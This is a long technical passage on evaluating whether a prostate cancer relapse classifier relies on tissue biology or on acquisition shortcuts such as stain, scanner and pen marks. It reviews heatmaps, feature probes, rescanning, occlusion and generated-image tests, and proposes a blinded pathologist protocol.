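An atlas could still help reveal acquisition effects. The researchers recorded which tissue classes fell into each cell of the atlas, and an assessor could record the microarray block, year and scanner in the same way. Cells filled mostly by one block would be worth examining more closely.

### Cues that sit in one place

Hägele and colleagues tested heatmaps by deliberately building faults into the training data. In one experiment, they replaced a square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner of every cancer patch with a single colour close to that of stained tissue. The square covered less than a thousandth of the patch and was hardly visible in some images. The network reached 100% accuracy on test patches with the same mark. Its heatmaps highlighted the corner, and a single affected patch was enough to reveal the fault.

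Two other experiments examined faults in training data that could easily arise by accident. In one, the labels on breast cancer images described only the cell in the centre of each patch. A network trained on these images responded mostly to the centre and sometimes missed cancer elsewhere. Training on randomly shifted patches spread the response more evenly and improved the detection of cancer cells from the heatmap by 5%. In the other, the researchers left dead tissue out of the training data for melanoma, and the network treated about half of the dead regions in the test images as evidence of cancer.

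In a similar case, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, combined 2,597 chest X-rays from an older collection without COVID-19 with 535 from a newer collection that included patients with and without it. They trained a classifier on embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a medical foundation model, and it reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. But in the newer collection, it classified 40% of the patients without COVID-19 as positive. The researchers then mapped which parts of two COVID-19 images made their embeddings similar, and the maps highlighted text printed on both. Making these maps required neither labels for a downstream task, such as relapse, nor a record of where each image came from.

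Le's thesis examines a model that predicts five-year survival from tissue slides of 1,381 patients with colorectal cancer, all operated on in Helsinki between 1982 and 2009. Le found attention on places that could not contain useful biology. In one wrongly classified case, several patches of bare glass inside the tissue outline received fairly high attention. In another, the model attended to a small group of tumour glands that had moved out of place during preparation. The attention map for that slide also showed that the model ignored the ink marks on the glass. Pen marks are a plausible shortcut because a pathologist may circle the worst area of a tumour, and an attention map is a sensible way to check whether a model uses them.

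Folds and tissue edges also appear in specific places, but how well a map shows them depends on the type of map. Bajger and colleagues sorted the activity of their prostate cancer detector into six patterns. Their pathologist described one as small round holes, typical of the tiny gland openings in carcinoma, and another as tissue edges. A simple model using only these six patterns reproduced 98.4% of the detector's decisions. In that model, the small holes counted towards cancer and the tissue edges counted against it.

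Grad-CAM hardly highlighted the edges. The area it highlighted and the edge pattern overlapped in only about 1% of their combined area. This is expected from a map of positive evidence, but a viewer could miss a cue that lowers the score. The simple model doesn't prove that the detector uses edges, since they may just be more common in benign tiles. For relapse, an assessor should make separate maps for high and low risk, or one map that keeps the sign.

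### Cues that cover the whole tissue

Stain has no location of its own. To see why this defeats a heatmap, take an invented classifier whose score is just the average darkness of the image:

score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

Each pixel contributes x/N to this model's output, where x is the pixel's darkness and N is the number of pixels, so a map of the contributions is brightest where the tissue is darkest. Nuclei are dark and tumours are often packed with them, so the map tends to highlight the tumour even though the model does not identify glands or cells.

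Suppose the laboratory stains the same slide for longer and every pixel becomes 20% darker. The score and all contributions rise by 20%. If each map had its own colour scale, the change would be hidden, as in the earlier example of a feature for gland edges, and a pathologist would see tumour highlighted both times.

A common colour scale for all images would show the difference in brightness. Hägele and colleagues used one to compare heatmaps from different tiles, although they scaled the maps in their illustrations locally. A plain gradient map would be uniform because the gradient of this score is 1/N everywhere, which would hint that the model does not use tissue structure. Real networks are more complicated, and their gradient maps rarely give such a clear hint.

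Section thickness affects the image much as stain does, because a thicker section contains more overlapping nuclei and looks darker. Sharpness is visible mainly at edges, so a model that relies on scanner sharpness would respond to the outlines of nuclei and glands. In Hägele and colleagues' cancer detectors, the strongest evidence lay on the nuclei, especially on their membranes and the small bodies inside them, which is where a pathologist would look for cancer. A relapse classifier that responds to focus or staining could produce the same map.

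Kauffmann and colleagues documented this kind of failure in D2Neighbors, a factory inspection system. It compares a photograph of a product with photographs of flawless ones and reports a defect if the pixels differ too much. Heatmaps showed that most of the evidence came from the pixels with the real defect and a smaller share from the background. The researchers then split the evidence into coarse shapes and fine detail, and found that much of the background share came from fine detail unrelated to defects.

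They then switched to software that smooths out fine detail when it shrinks the photographs. The F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The system now missed 26% of the defects instead of 4%, although the images were better. Someone who checked only whether the heatmap covered the defect would have approved the system. Changing the scanner or compression can remove fine detail from tissue images in much the same way.

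The Helsinki thesis contains a possible case in cancer prognosis. Le collected the 50 patches with the highest attention from each image the model classified with at least 80% confidence, and sorted them into 75 clusters by their embeddings. The patch counts in the ten most informative clusters explained 74% of the variation in predicted risk. Many of these clusters showed recognisable tissue, such as the loose, immature connective tissue that often surrounds aggressive tumours. But a few of the top clusters consisted of pale patches or plain collagen, even though Le had normalised the colours.

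The pale clusters suggest that staining affects the predictions, but they don't prove it, because loose connective tissue is naturally pale. Le also infers some dependence on stain from the small rise in AUROC after normalisation, from 0.74 to 0.75. This is weak evidence, since a model that ignored stain would also gain little. A model that used stain as a shortcut might even lose accuracy after normalisation.

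Elsewhere the thesis argues that the features reflect tissue structure and not technical variation, because patches from the same slide lie far apart on a t-SNE map. This doesn't rule out a staining effect, since a laboratory stains many slides in one batch and patches could group by batch without grouping by slide. A two-dimensional map also preserves only part of the information in an embedding, so the embeddings may still identify the slide. In the study by Ebbert and Della Corte, probes identified the source slide of most prostate patches. Colouring the map by year of surgery would be a better check, and training a probe to predict the year would be better still.

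### Strong examples and ordinary behaviour

A feature's strongest patches may also be a poor guide to how the feature affects the score. The Hamburg classifier uses each feature's average activity over a core. Suppose a core has 200 patches, and a feature's activity is 5 in two patches with fused glands and 0.2 in the other 198. The two strong patches add 10 to the total and the weak ones add 39.6, so about 80% of the average comes from patches that a display of the strongest examples would leave out.

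If longer staining raises the weak responses from 0.2 to 0.3, the feature's average rises by 40%, from 0.248 to 0.347. The top patches would still show fused glands, and a pathologist could describe them correctly without learning anything about the weak responses that changed the risk score.

A feature can also fail to respond where it should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this on language model features in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They took texts that activated a feature, had another model write similar ones, and counted how often the feature responded to the new texts. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth.

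Most interpretable features behaved as their examples suggested, but about 6% did not. Average reliability also fell as the autoencoders grew to include more features. These rates may not hold for tissue images. Still, finding cribriform glands in three patches that activate a relapse feature doesn't show that the feature responds to cribriform glands in general.

Someone also has to describe the pattern in words, and the same tissue can fit several descriptions. A patch from an aggressive tumour may contain fused glands, large nuclei, inflammation and dense connective tissue. A viewer who expects the model to have found poor differentiation will find support in that patch, as may one who expects inflammation.

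*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this goes wrong even without a human viewer. The researchers tried to describe classifiers automatically, using a list of 989 terms for tissue structures. They tested the method on seven tasks with known answers, because pathologists define those cancer types largely by their appearance. They compared each description with a reference written from the literature and scored the match from 0 to 1.

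Scoring every term by its similarity to the image produced descriptions that reached 0.11, compared with 0.09 for randomly chosen terms, a difference well within chance. Many unrelated terms resembled the same patch, so the method found support for almost any description. Allowing only a few terms, which had to compete to account for the embedding, raised the score to 0.47. A faster version that works on the whole slide reached 0.50.

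That is a large improvement, and it produces descriptions that a pathologist can check. But the list can't separate biology from acquisition well, because all its terms describe tissue. A classifier that relied on staining would still be described in terms of tissue, with the rest left unexplained. An assessor could add terms such as "dark stain" and "out of focus" to the list and see whether they describe the regions better than the tissue terms do.

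### Can viewers find a cue they don't know about?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this practice most directly in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to predict bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds from photographs. In each task, they added an artificial cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They then confirmed that the model relied on the cue by adding it to other images. They counted a model as flawed if this switched more than 85% of those images to that class, and as normal if no cue switched more than 10%.

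Because the researchers knew where each cue was, they could compare the maps with the right answer. They measured visual similarity on a scale where values of 0.2 to 0.4 are weak and values above 0.75 are high. Four types of gradient map scored 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag, depending on the task. For the blur, the same methods scored only 0.13 to 0.35. (An appendix also lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for blur in the hand X-rays, without explaining the difference.)

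Of these cues, blur is the most like a difference between scanners. But a real scanner difference would be harder to show on a map, because a scanner changes the sharpness of the whole image, while this blur was confined to the background and so had a specific location.

The maps also raised false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues showed the tag to normal models, which ignored it, the maps still resembled a map of the tag, with similarities of 0.41 to 0.81. Gradient maps tend to highlight strong edges, such as those of a tag, whether or not they matter to the prediction. A bright background or fold on a map is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of a shortcut. The same caution applies to the Hamburg scanner features that respond to the background.

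An assessor who doesn't know the cue may also have no images that show it clearly. On images without the tag, three of the four methods gave clearly different maps for flawed and normal models, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42. But an assessor with only one model can't make that comparison, and the maps wouldn't show which differences matter.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate dog-breed models from 1 (definitely don't deploy it) to 5 (definitely do). People who saw only predictions and had no warning about possible cues gave flawed models a median rating of 4. Those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave flawed models a 3 and normal models a 4. The maps made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the flawed models.

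Only one group rejected them, with a median of 2. Its members knew about the possible cues and used a method called TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a user-supplied concept, such as "hospital tag". So people succeeded when they already suspected the right cue and had a tool to test it. For a relapse classifier, this is a reason to list possible cues from the laboratory's records before looking at any heatmap.

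*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing how well different methods do so. The two positions are partly compatible, because an explanation can contain a measurable trace of a cue that people fail to notice. Even a good score on planted cues would not show how well a method detects a subtle difference in staining.

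### Measuring cells in the high-attention areas

Measuring what the image regions contain can make interpreting them less subjective. Naji, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning-based interpretable prediction of recurrence of diffuse large B-cell lymphoma*, studied 306 microarray cores from 167 patients, 47 of whom had a recurrence. They trained an attention model to predict recurrence, took the 20 patches with the highest attention from each correctly classified core, and used software to outline the cell nuclei. In patients with a recurrence, the nuclei were on average 10.8 square micrometres larger and had more irregular outlines, both known signs of aggressive tumours.

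This gives a firmer result than saying the patches "look aggressive", and other researchers can repeat it. But using only correctly classified cores undermines it. Suppose 100 patients have a recurrence and 100 do not, and half of each group have large nuclei, so nuclear size is useless for predicting recurrence. A model that predicts recurrence for everyone with large nuclei would correctly classify the 50 patients with large nuclei who have a recurrence and the 50 with small nuclei who do not. Among these 100 patients, nuclear size would perfectly separate those with a recurrence from those without.

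The measurement can therefore show what the model responds to, but not that the cue predicts the disease. The same thing would happen with any other cue. For example, if the model predicted recurrence from dark stain, the correctly classified patients with a recurrence would all have dark slides, and software might draw larger outlines around darker nuclei.

This matters here because the lymphoma model barely worked. The paper's headline F1 score is 0.88, evidently with freedom from recurrence as the outcome to detect. Most patients had no recurrence, so that score is easy to reach. Another setting in the paper has an F1 score of 0.86 and a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5, as if the model had called every patient recurrence-free. The comparison of models lists an AUROC of only 0.55 beside the headline accuracy and F1 score.

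Naji and colleagues also didn't measure nuclei in low-attention patches, so their results can't show whether the model gives more attention to large nuclei or whether these patients have larger nuclei everywhere. The final analysis included 18 patients with a recurrence and 20 without, with about 64 nuclei each. Nuclei from one patient resemble each other, so a test that treats them as independent would give p-values that are too small. Naji and colleagues don't say whether their tests did this.

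A better analysis would measure nuclei in all cores, including misclassified ones, and in patches with high, medium and low attention. It would also compare patients within the same microarray. If nuclear size correlated with the model's score within each array, stain differences between arrays could not explain the correlation.

### A blinded reading protocol

Pathologists can still learn a good deal from high-activation regions if the assessor chooses the images fairly and uses a test that could show the pathologists' interpretations to be wrong. For a classifier like the one from Hamburg, the procedure could be as follows.

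1. Before making any pictures, write down which results would count against biology.
2. For each relapse feature, sort the patches by activity and divide them into five groups that each supply a fifth of the feature's total activity. Draw equally from every group and add patches with no activity. In the earlier example, the two strongest patches would fill one group and the 198 weak ones would supply the other four.
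3. Include men who relapsed and men who did not, with both high and low predicted risk, from many blocks and years.
4. Add control features that respond to acquisition, such as those that best separate two scanners or two blocks, and some features chosen at random. Display all of them in the same format and on a common colour scale.
5. Ask several pathologists to name what the patches have in common. Don't tell them the outcome, the predicted risk, the scanner or the type of feature. Let them answer "stain, focus or preparation" and "no common pattern".
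6. Show them pairs of new patches from the same core and ask which one activates the feature more.

Wrongly classified cases belong in the sample because they can expose a crude rule that works in most patients and so looks sound when only correct cases are reviewed. Le found that colorectal patients whom the model wrongly expected to survive often had many neutrophils, a type of inflammatory cell, in their high-attention patches. The model seemed to associate inflammation in general with survival, although the established evidence links better outcomes to other immune cells.

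The controls show whether the readers can distinguish anything. Tian and colleagues used a similar design, asking people to judge 102 texts without knowing their origin. Some were real examples of a feature and others belonged to a different feature. The readers rated 96% of the real examples as closely related or indistinguishable, and none of the unrelated ones. Passing this test made their judgements of the remaining texts credible.

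For a relapse classifier, the important comparison is between relapse features and acquisition features. Suppose the pathologists name a tissue structure for 24 of 30 relapse features (80%) and for about 75% of 30 scanner features. The standard error of the difference is about 11 percentage points, so a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. If the rates were 80% and 20%, the pictures would clearly separate the two types of feature.

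Agreement between readers has to be measured separately, which takes more than the single pathologist used in the study by Bajger and colleagues. Kappa measures this agreement with the same correction for chance as each term of the corrected DoRI. If two readers choose the same name 70% of the time and would do so 25% of the time by chance, kappa is (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.6. A low kappa means that the names depend on the reader. When kappa is high, the readers see the same structure, but the feature may not be using it.

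The pairs in the last step test that more directly. Both patches come from the same core, so they share a section, a stain and a scanner. A reader who understands the feature should often pick the more active one. With 100 pairs, guessing gives between 40 and 60 correct answers about 95% of the time. A result in that range would mean the proposed name doesn't predict the feature's behaviour.

A feature could do well on these pairs and still respond to glands more strongly when the stain is dark. The assessor can check for this by taking patches that the pathologists gave the same name, ideally from men with the same tumour grade, and comparing the feature's activity across blocks and scanners. The criteria written down at the start might then list three results, any of which would count against the claim that the pictures show a classifier relying on biology, however much tumour the brightest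 regions contain. The first is that the readers name tissue structures no more often for relapse features than for acquisition features. The second is that they choose the more active patch no better than chance. The third is that the activity for one named structure differs more between blocks than between that structure and ordinary tissue.

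## Changing the image or the features and watching the prediction

A heatmap shows where a model responds, but the tumour, the stain and the scanner all affect the same pixels. An assessor can separate their effects by changing one thing, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the two predictions for the same patient. For example, staining the tissue for longer would raise the score of the invented classifier that responds only to darkness, even though its heatmap would still highlight the tumour.

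The assessor can change either the acquisition or the tissue while holding the other fixed. If the classifier relies on biology, its predictions should change little when the acquisition changes and substantially when the tissue changes.

### Rescanning and recutting the same tumour

Scanning one slide on two machines is the cleanest experiment, because the patient, section and stain stay the same. Testing a different stain usually requires a neighbouring section, and testing a different section thickness always does, so the cells in the image change too.

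The Hamburg archive contains both kinds of comparison. Westhaeusser and colleagues had one image from each of six sets for 1,537 men, and they compared the concordance index across the sets. This index is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the man who relapsed sooner has the higher score. A pair is comparable if the records show who relapsed first. Suppose A relapsed after one year and B after four, C left the study after three years without a relapse, and D was still well after eight. Nobody knows whether C relapsed before B or D, so the comparable pairs are A with each of the others, and B with D. If the scores of A, B, C and D are 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, only B and D are in the wrong order. Three of the four pairs are then in the right order, and the index is 0.75.

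The table gives results for the baseline model and PCAI, the team's second, more robust model. Each loss is in percentage points relative to the same model's result on standard images.

| Images | Baseline | Loss | PCAI | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.645 | – | 0.667 | – |
| Other scanner | 0.595 | 5.0 | 0.645 | 2.2 |
| Long stain | 0.582 | 6.3 | 0.624 | 4.3 |
| Second core | 0.574 | 7.1 | 0.636 | 3.1 |
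| 10 µm sections | 0.573 | 7.2 | 0.608 | 5.9 |
| 1 µm sections | 0.560 | 8.5 | 0.614 | 5.3 |

Very thin sections harmed the baseline most, and the other scanner harmed it least. The abstract gives a maximum loss of 6.2 points, but this equals PCAI's largest gain over the baseline, on the second core, so the abstract may mistakenly report that gain as a loss.

The baseline lost more accuracy on the second cores than on the long-stained ones, even though the laboratory followed its standard procedure for the second cores. A different piece of the same cancer can apparently reduce accuracy as much as a drastic change of protocol. If the thin, thick and long-stained images also show different spots, as Westhaeusser and colleagues report, the change of tissue could explain most of the accuracy lost on those images.

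The protocol probably matters too, because Witte and colleagues' base model lost much less accuracy on the second core than on any of the three altered protocols.

### What domain-adversarial training added

PCAI uses domain-adversarial training, which tries to remove acquisition information while the network learns. The network has two outputs that share an embedding. One predicts relapse and the other predicts the acquisition domain. Training adjusts the domain output to recognise the domain as accurately as possible, but adjusts the embedding to make this harder. For the embedding, the quantity to minimise is

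L = L_relapse − μ · L_domain

where each L on the right is the error of one output and μ sets the balance between them. If training succeeds, the embedding still predicts relapse but no longer identifies the domain.

This can also remove biology that differs between domains. PCAI's training domains included first and second cores, and a pathologist had chosen the first core as the most characteristic of the cancer. The network could therefore have learned to ignore signs of tumour that are more common in first cores. Its result on first cores improved, so any such harm was smaller than the benefit of the other changes.

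PCAI lost an average of under 3 points on the other scanner and the second cores, which were part of its training data, compared with about 6 for the baseline. On the three protocols that neither model had trained on, PCAI lost an average of 5.2 points and the baseline lost 7.3, so PCAI still lost a good deal of accuracy on unfamiliar preparations.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the adversarial step, because PCAI also had a larger training set and software that adjusts the colours of images on which its predictions seem unreliable. The colour adjustment alone raised AUROC by an average of 0.9 points across the Hamburg and American microarrays. An assessor would need to compare PCAI with a model trained on the same images without the adversarial step, but the main results don't include one.

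(The patient counts are also hard to reconcile. The paper states that no patient was in both the training and test data, but PCAI trained on 6,937 of the 8,157 Hamburg patients, which leaves 1,220. At least 317 of the 1,537 men in the comparison therefore seem to have been in the training data, which could flatter the results on familiar preparations.)

### Equal AUROC, different scores

A doctor deciding on treatment looks at one patient's score, not at the order of all the scores. Suppose a hospital offers radiotherapy to every man with a score above 0.35, and scans the slides of the five patients from the first section on three machines:

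| Patient | Relapsed | Scanner 1 | Scanner 2 | Scanner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| B | yes | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| C | no | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| D | no | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| E | no | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The AUROC is 5/6 on all three scanners. Scanner 2 adds 0.1 to every score. This leaves the ranking unchanged but moves D over the threshold, so he would get radiotherapy he doesn't need. Scanner 3 gives the same average score as scanner 1, but C no longer gets treatment and E now does.

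The correlation between scanners 1 and 2 is 1 even though one decision in five changes, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee that decisions stay the same. Correlation is still useful for identifying scanner 3, whose correlation with scanner 1 is −0.40.

The lung cancer model EAGLE predicts whether a tumour has a mutation in the gene EGFR, which affects the choice of first treatment. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested it on slides from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Its AUROC was 0.870 on a Philips scanner, 0.877 on an Aperio and 0.884 on a Pramana.

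Campanella and colleagues had scans of 224 slides from all three scanners. The correlation between scores was 0.935 for Aperio and Pramana, but 0.828 for Philips and Aperio and 0.832 for Philips and Pramana. They take these figures as evidence of robustness, but at a correlation of 0.83, one scanner's scores leave about 31% of the variation in the other's unexplained, which the nearly equal AUROCs don't show.

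Whether a change in score affects a patient depends on the thresholds. In the least cautious version of the team's proposed workflow, a patient skips a rapid genetic test if the score is below 0.038 or above 0.995. A patient whose slide scores 0.03 on one scanner and 0.05 on another would get the test only with the second scanner, though such a small difference would barely affect the correlation.

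The assessor should subtract the two scores for each patient and report the average difference, the standard deviation of the differences, and the share of treatment decisions that change in each direction. Scanning some slides twice on the same machine shows how much of the spread is ordinary noise. The hospital can subtract a constant difference from the scores, but a wide scatter is harder to correct because the error differs from patient to patient.

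These comparisons don't require knowing who relapsed, so a hospital can use slides from last month's operations and include men who later drop out of follow-up. The results can also be more precise than a comparison of AUROCs. If 61 of 1,220 men get a different decision on the second scanner, the share is 5%, with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points.

Witte and colleagues report nearly equal AUROCs for their two scanners, but they don't report how much each man's predicted risk differs between the scanners. They could calculate this from the predictions they already have.

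The direction in which the score shifts can also help to distinguish a shortcut from mere sensitivity to the change. If pale slides in the training data came from men who rarely relapsed, a classifier that uses paleness as a shortcut should give lower scores when the laboratory makes a slide paler. This evidence is strongest when the correlation in the training data is the opposite of what biology would predict. It is weaker in this example because dark nuclei are a real sign of malignancy, so a classifier with no shortcut might also give a paler slide a lower score.

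### Thirty hospitals staining one tumour

In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut 30 neighbouring sections from one case of each of 14 soft tissue tumours. Thirty British hospitals each stained one section per case by their usual method. The team then scanned the slides on three machines, which gave 1,243 usable images.

The measured stain colours clustered more by scanner than by hospital. On a t-SNE map, the embeddings of UNI-v2, a foundation model, also grouped by scanner within each tumour type, but not clearly by hospital. For H0-mini on the PLISM images, by contrast, a change of stain did far more harm than a change of scanner. The two studies used different models and tests, and the routine methods of 30 hospitals may vary less than the stains in PLISM. An assessor can't assume that either result applies to another classifier.

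In a second experiment, Chai and colleagues took eight cases of each tumour type, all stained at one hospital, and scanned every slide on the three scanners. They trained a separate tumour classifier on each scanner's images and tested all three on Aperio images. With CONCH-v1.5, Virchow and PRISM, accuracy dropped noticeably when the training images came from another scanner. With UNI-v2, accuracy stayed high. The scanner was still visible in that model's embeddings, but the classifier barely used that information.

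A drawback of using neighbouring sections is that their tissue can differ. Thirty sections, each 4 micrometres thick, span 0.12 millimetres, and a nucleus is usually less than a tenth of that across, so the first and last sections contain different cells. A small group of aggressive glands may appear in one but not the other.

A control can measure this effect. The assessor has the home laboratory stain two neighbouring sections in the same way and compares their scores. Suppose the differences between such pairs have a standard deviation of 0.05, and those between sections from two laboratories have one of 0.08. If the two effects are independent, the laboratories account for

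√(0.08² − 0.05²) ≈ 0.06

Without the control, an assessor would attribute the whole 0.08 to the stain. The distance between the sections should be the same in both comparisons, and the sections should be assigned to laboratories at random.

### Removing and inserting tissue

Occlusion is the simplest way to change the tissue while keeping the acquisition the same. The assessor covers part of the image, runs the model again and records how much the score changes. The model may respond to the sharp edges of a grey square, which real tissue doesn't have. If the model pools patch embeddings, the assessor can delete patches instead of covering them.

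Deleting regions of an image can test whether a region is necessary for a high score, meaning the score drops without it, or sufficient, meaning the region alone keeps the score high. Kaczmarzyk, Van Alsten and colleagues (2026) ran both tests with a method called HIPPO in *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer*. Their project, MAKO, compares 14 image models, 12 of them pathology foundation models. The team used slides from 1,339 women in North Carolina to train attention models on these models' embeddings. The attention models predict a recurrence risk score based on gene activity rather than recurrence itself.

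The necessity test used slides that a model had rated as high risk, with a probability above 0.5. Every patch that overlapped the tumour was deleted. The predicted probability fell for all 14 models, and each fall was statistically significant. However, the average fall ranged from 0.12 to 1.77 standard deviations, so for at least one model the tumour made little difference.

For the sufficiency test, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues deleted everything except the tumour. Seven models showed no significant change and six gave higher probabilities. The two models that had not been trained on pathology images showed the largest increases, 0.65 and 0.72 standard deviations. The researchers conclude that tumour regions were necessary for high-risk predictions and, in most models, sufficient.

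A rise in predicted risk doesn't necessarily mean the deleted tissue had counted towards low risk. If two tumour patches contribute 2 each and two other patches contribute 0, the average of all four is 1. Deleting the two non-tumour patches raises the average to 2, although they carried no evidence in either direction. The lack of a significant change in seven models is weak evidence of sufficiency unless the test could have detected a change large enough to matter.

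The necessity test also needs a control. The team selected slides because their scores were high, and such slides will tend to score lower after almost any disturbance. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen patches would show how much of the drop is due to losing the tumour, but the article describes no such control.

Another complication is that software located the tumours from pen marks on the glass. If some of the deleted patches contained ink, a model that used ink as a shortcut would also have appeared to rely on the tumour.

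HIPPO can also insert tissue. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues took five high-risk and five low-risk slides and tried adding each patch from a high-risk slide to a low-risk one. They kept the patch that raised the predicted score most, then repeated the search with the rest. They stopped when the score crossed the high-risk threshold or they had used a quarter of the high-risk slide's patches.

This produced 120 patches totalling about 2 square millimetres of tissue. They showed irregular nuclei, dividing cells, dead tissue and invasive growth, with few immune cells. Adding them to other low- and medium-risk slides raised the predicted score every time, also with other foundation models.

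That is better evidence than a gallery of high-attention patches, because the team measured the effect of each patch on the score. But inserting a patch also inserts its stain. A model that responded to dark stain would select dark patches from the high-risk slides, many of which would contain tumour. Testing other foundation models doesn't rule this out, because the team trained all the classifiers on the same women's slides and any of them could have learned the same shortcut. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues caution that HIPPO reveals what causes the model's output, not what causes the disease.

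In Hamburg, an assessor could keep the stain nearly constant by swapping patches only between men in the same microarray block. As a control, the assessor could insert benign tissue from the high-risk men. If that tissue raises the score as much as their tumour tissue does, something other than the tumour is responsible.

### Predicting relapse from bare glass

The same method can test the slide background, which contains no biology. The background is a good candidate because some of the Hamburg scanner features respond to it. An assessor could delete the background patches and compare the scores, then predict relapse from those patches alone. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 in the second test would be strong evidence of a shortcut, since bare glass can't show how aggressive a tumour is.

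The Hamburg images should contain enough glass to try this. The cropped square is about 512 micrometres wide and a core is about 600 across, so the corners of the square extend beyond the tissue. If the core is round and centred, about 6% of the square is glass. The assessor would have to compute embeddings from the glass alone, because a foundation model that processes the whole square can mix information from the tissue into the background patches. The size of the corners can also reveal the shape of the core, so equal-sized crops of glass would be safer.

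An AUROC of 0.5 would be less informative. Eosin colours tissue but hardly affects clean glass, so a classifier could still use the stain.

### When one cue covers for another

Removal tests can miss a cue that appears twice. Suppose the model's score depends only on the strongest area of fused glands in a core, and two areas are equally strong. Deleting either one leaves the score unchanged, so each looks irrelevant, but deleting both makes the score drop sharply. An assessor should therefore remove related regions or features together as well as one at a time.

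Deleting all the tumour from a core may also make the classifier's score arbitrary, because nearly all the Hamburg cores contain tumour and the classifier was trained on few or no images without it. Replacing the tumour with tissue from another man in the same block produces a more realistic image, although unnatural borders may still affect the score if the model processes neighbouring patches together.

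### Switching features off

When a change isn't confined to a part of the image that can be deleted, an assessor can instead edit the features of a sparse autoencoder. In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) trained one on more than 120 million patches from 32 types of cancer. Their autoencoder represents each patch with 30 active features.

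They used it to examine a classifier that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes. For 1,000 patches that the classifier had labelled as tumour, they ranked the features by their influence on the prediction and switched them off in that order. Switching off the top five changed the label to normal in more than 80% of the patches.

The classifier's decisions appear to depend on a few features. Those features may not be biological, because changing an influential ink feature would also have changed the labels. Kim and colleagues therefore compared the features with gene activity measured at 18,582 spots on tissue from four patients. The most influential feature had a correlation of 0.49 with the activity of the gene PIGR, and the wider set of genes linked to it included markers of epithelial cells, the type from which breast cancer arises. Four patients is a small sample, but gene activity is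 a useful check because it isn't measured from the image's colours.

The team also identified five features that respond to folds in the tissue and set them to zero. An assessor could do the same with a relapse classifier, without changing its weights, to see whether folds affect its scores.

Keeping the weights unchanged is important because a retrained classifier can recover lost information from the remaining features. Witte and colleagues retrained their relapse classifier after masking, so their AUROCs measure how well relapse can be predicted without the masked features, but not how much the original classifier relied on them.

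The paired Hamburg scans allow a direct test of the original classifier. Because it is linear, the change in its score between the two scans of a core, before conversion to a probability, is an exact sum over the features:

change = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w₃₈₄₀Δ₃₈₄₀

Here w is a feature's relapse weight and Δ is the change in its average activity from ScanA to ScanB. Suppose three features change by 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, and their relapse weights are 0, 1.5 and 2. Multiplying each change by its weight gives contributions of 0, 0.3 and −0.2, which total 0.1. The feature that changes most has no effect, and the other two partly cancel out. They might not cancel on a third scanner, so a small total is less reassuring when the individual contributions are large.

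Witte and colleagues already calculated the changes in activity for their map of the features. Multiplying those changes by the relapse weights would show which features raise or lower each man's score when the scanner changes.

The effect of an edit may depend on the scanner. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) tracks 69 named features. In tumour tissue, they account for a median of 38% of all feature activity on Leica and Grundium scans but only 31% on Hamamatsu scans, so switching them off would remove a smaller part of the representation on Hamamatsu scans. An assessor could not have detected this difference from the number of active features or the reconstruction error, which were similar on all three scanners.

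### Generated images of altered tissue

A counterfactual image shows the same tissue with one change, such as more lymphocytes (a type of immune cell), so that the assessor can see how the change affects the prediction. To make such images, Kim and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to turn embeddings back into pictures of tissue. When they raised the activity of a "lymphocyte" feature in steps, the pictures showed more and more lymphocytes.

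Other edits changed several things at once. Raising the second most influential feature of the lymph node classifier added both lymphocytes and tumour cells with large, dark nuclei. In lung cancer, editing a feature that seemed to represent glands with a particular bulging shape also changed the tissue around them. This wasn't clear from the patches with the highest activation. If a relapse score rose after such an edit, an assessor couldn't attribute the rise to one type of cell.

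The generated picture may also differ from what the classifier received. In this method the assessor can edit the embedding and pass it straight to the classifier, while the generator turns the edited embedding into a picture for people to view. The generator adds whatever usually accompanies the edited feature in its training images, so if tumours in those images tend to be stained darker, adding tumour may darken the whole picture.

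An edit that fails any of three checks has changed more than the tissue. First, when an assessor computes a new embedding from the generated picture and runs the relapse classifier on it, the score should be close to the one from the edited embedding. Second, a scanner probe should give the same result before and after the edit. Third, the average colour of the bare glass should not change.

Newer methods are designed to give finer control. *CPathOGen* (2026) lets users control the structure and location of the stained tissue it generates. *SCALE* (2026) extends local edits across a whole slide, because the tissue that affects a prediction is often too widely spread for changing a single patch to have much effect. This is less of a problem with microarray cores because they are small.

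The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that image generators can add artificial textures or produce biologically impossible nuclei and tissue arrangements, and that experts have to review the results. For a relapse classifier, pathologists could look at real and generated patches without knowing which is which, and the assessor could discard the edits that the pathologists recognise as artificial.

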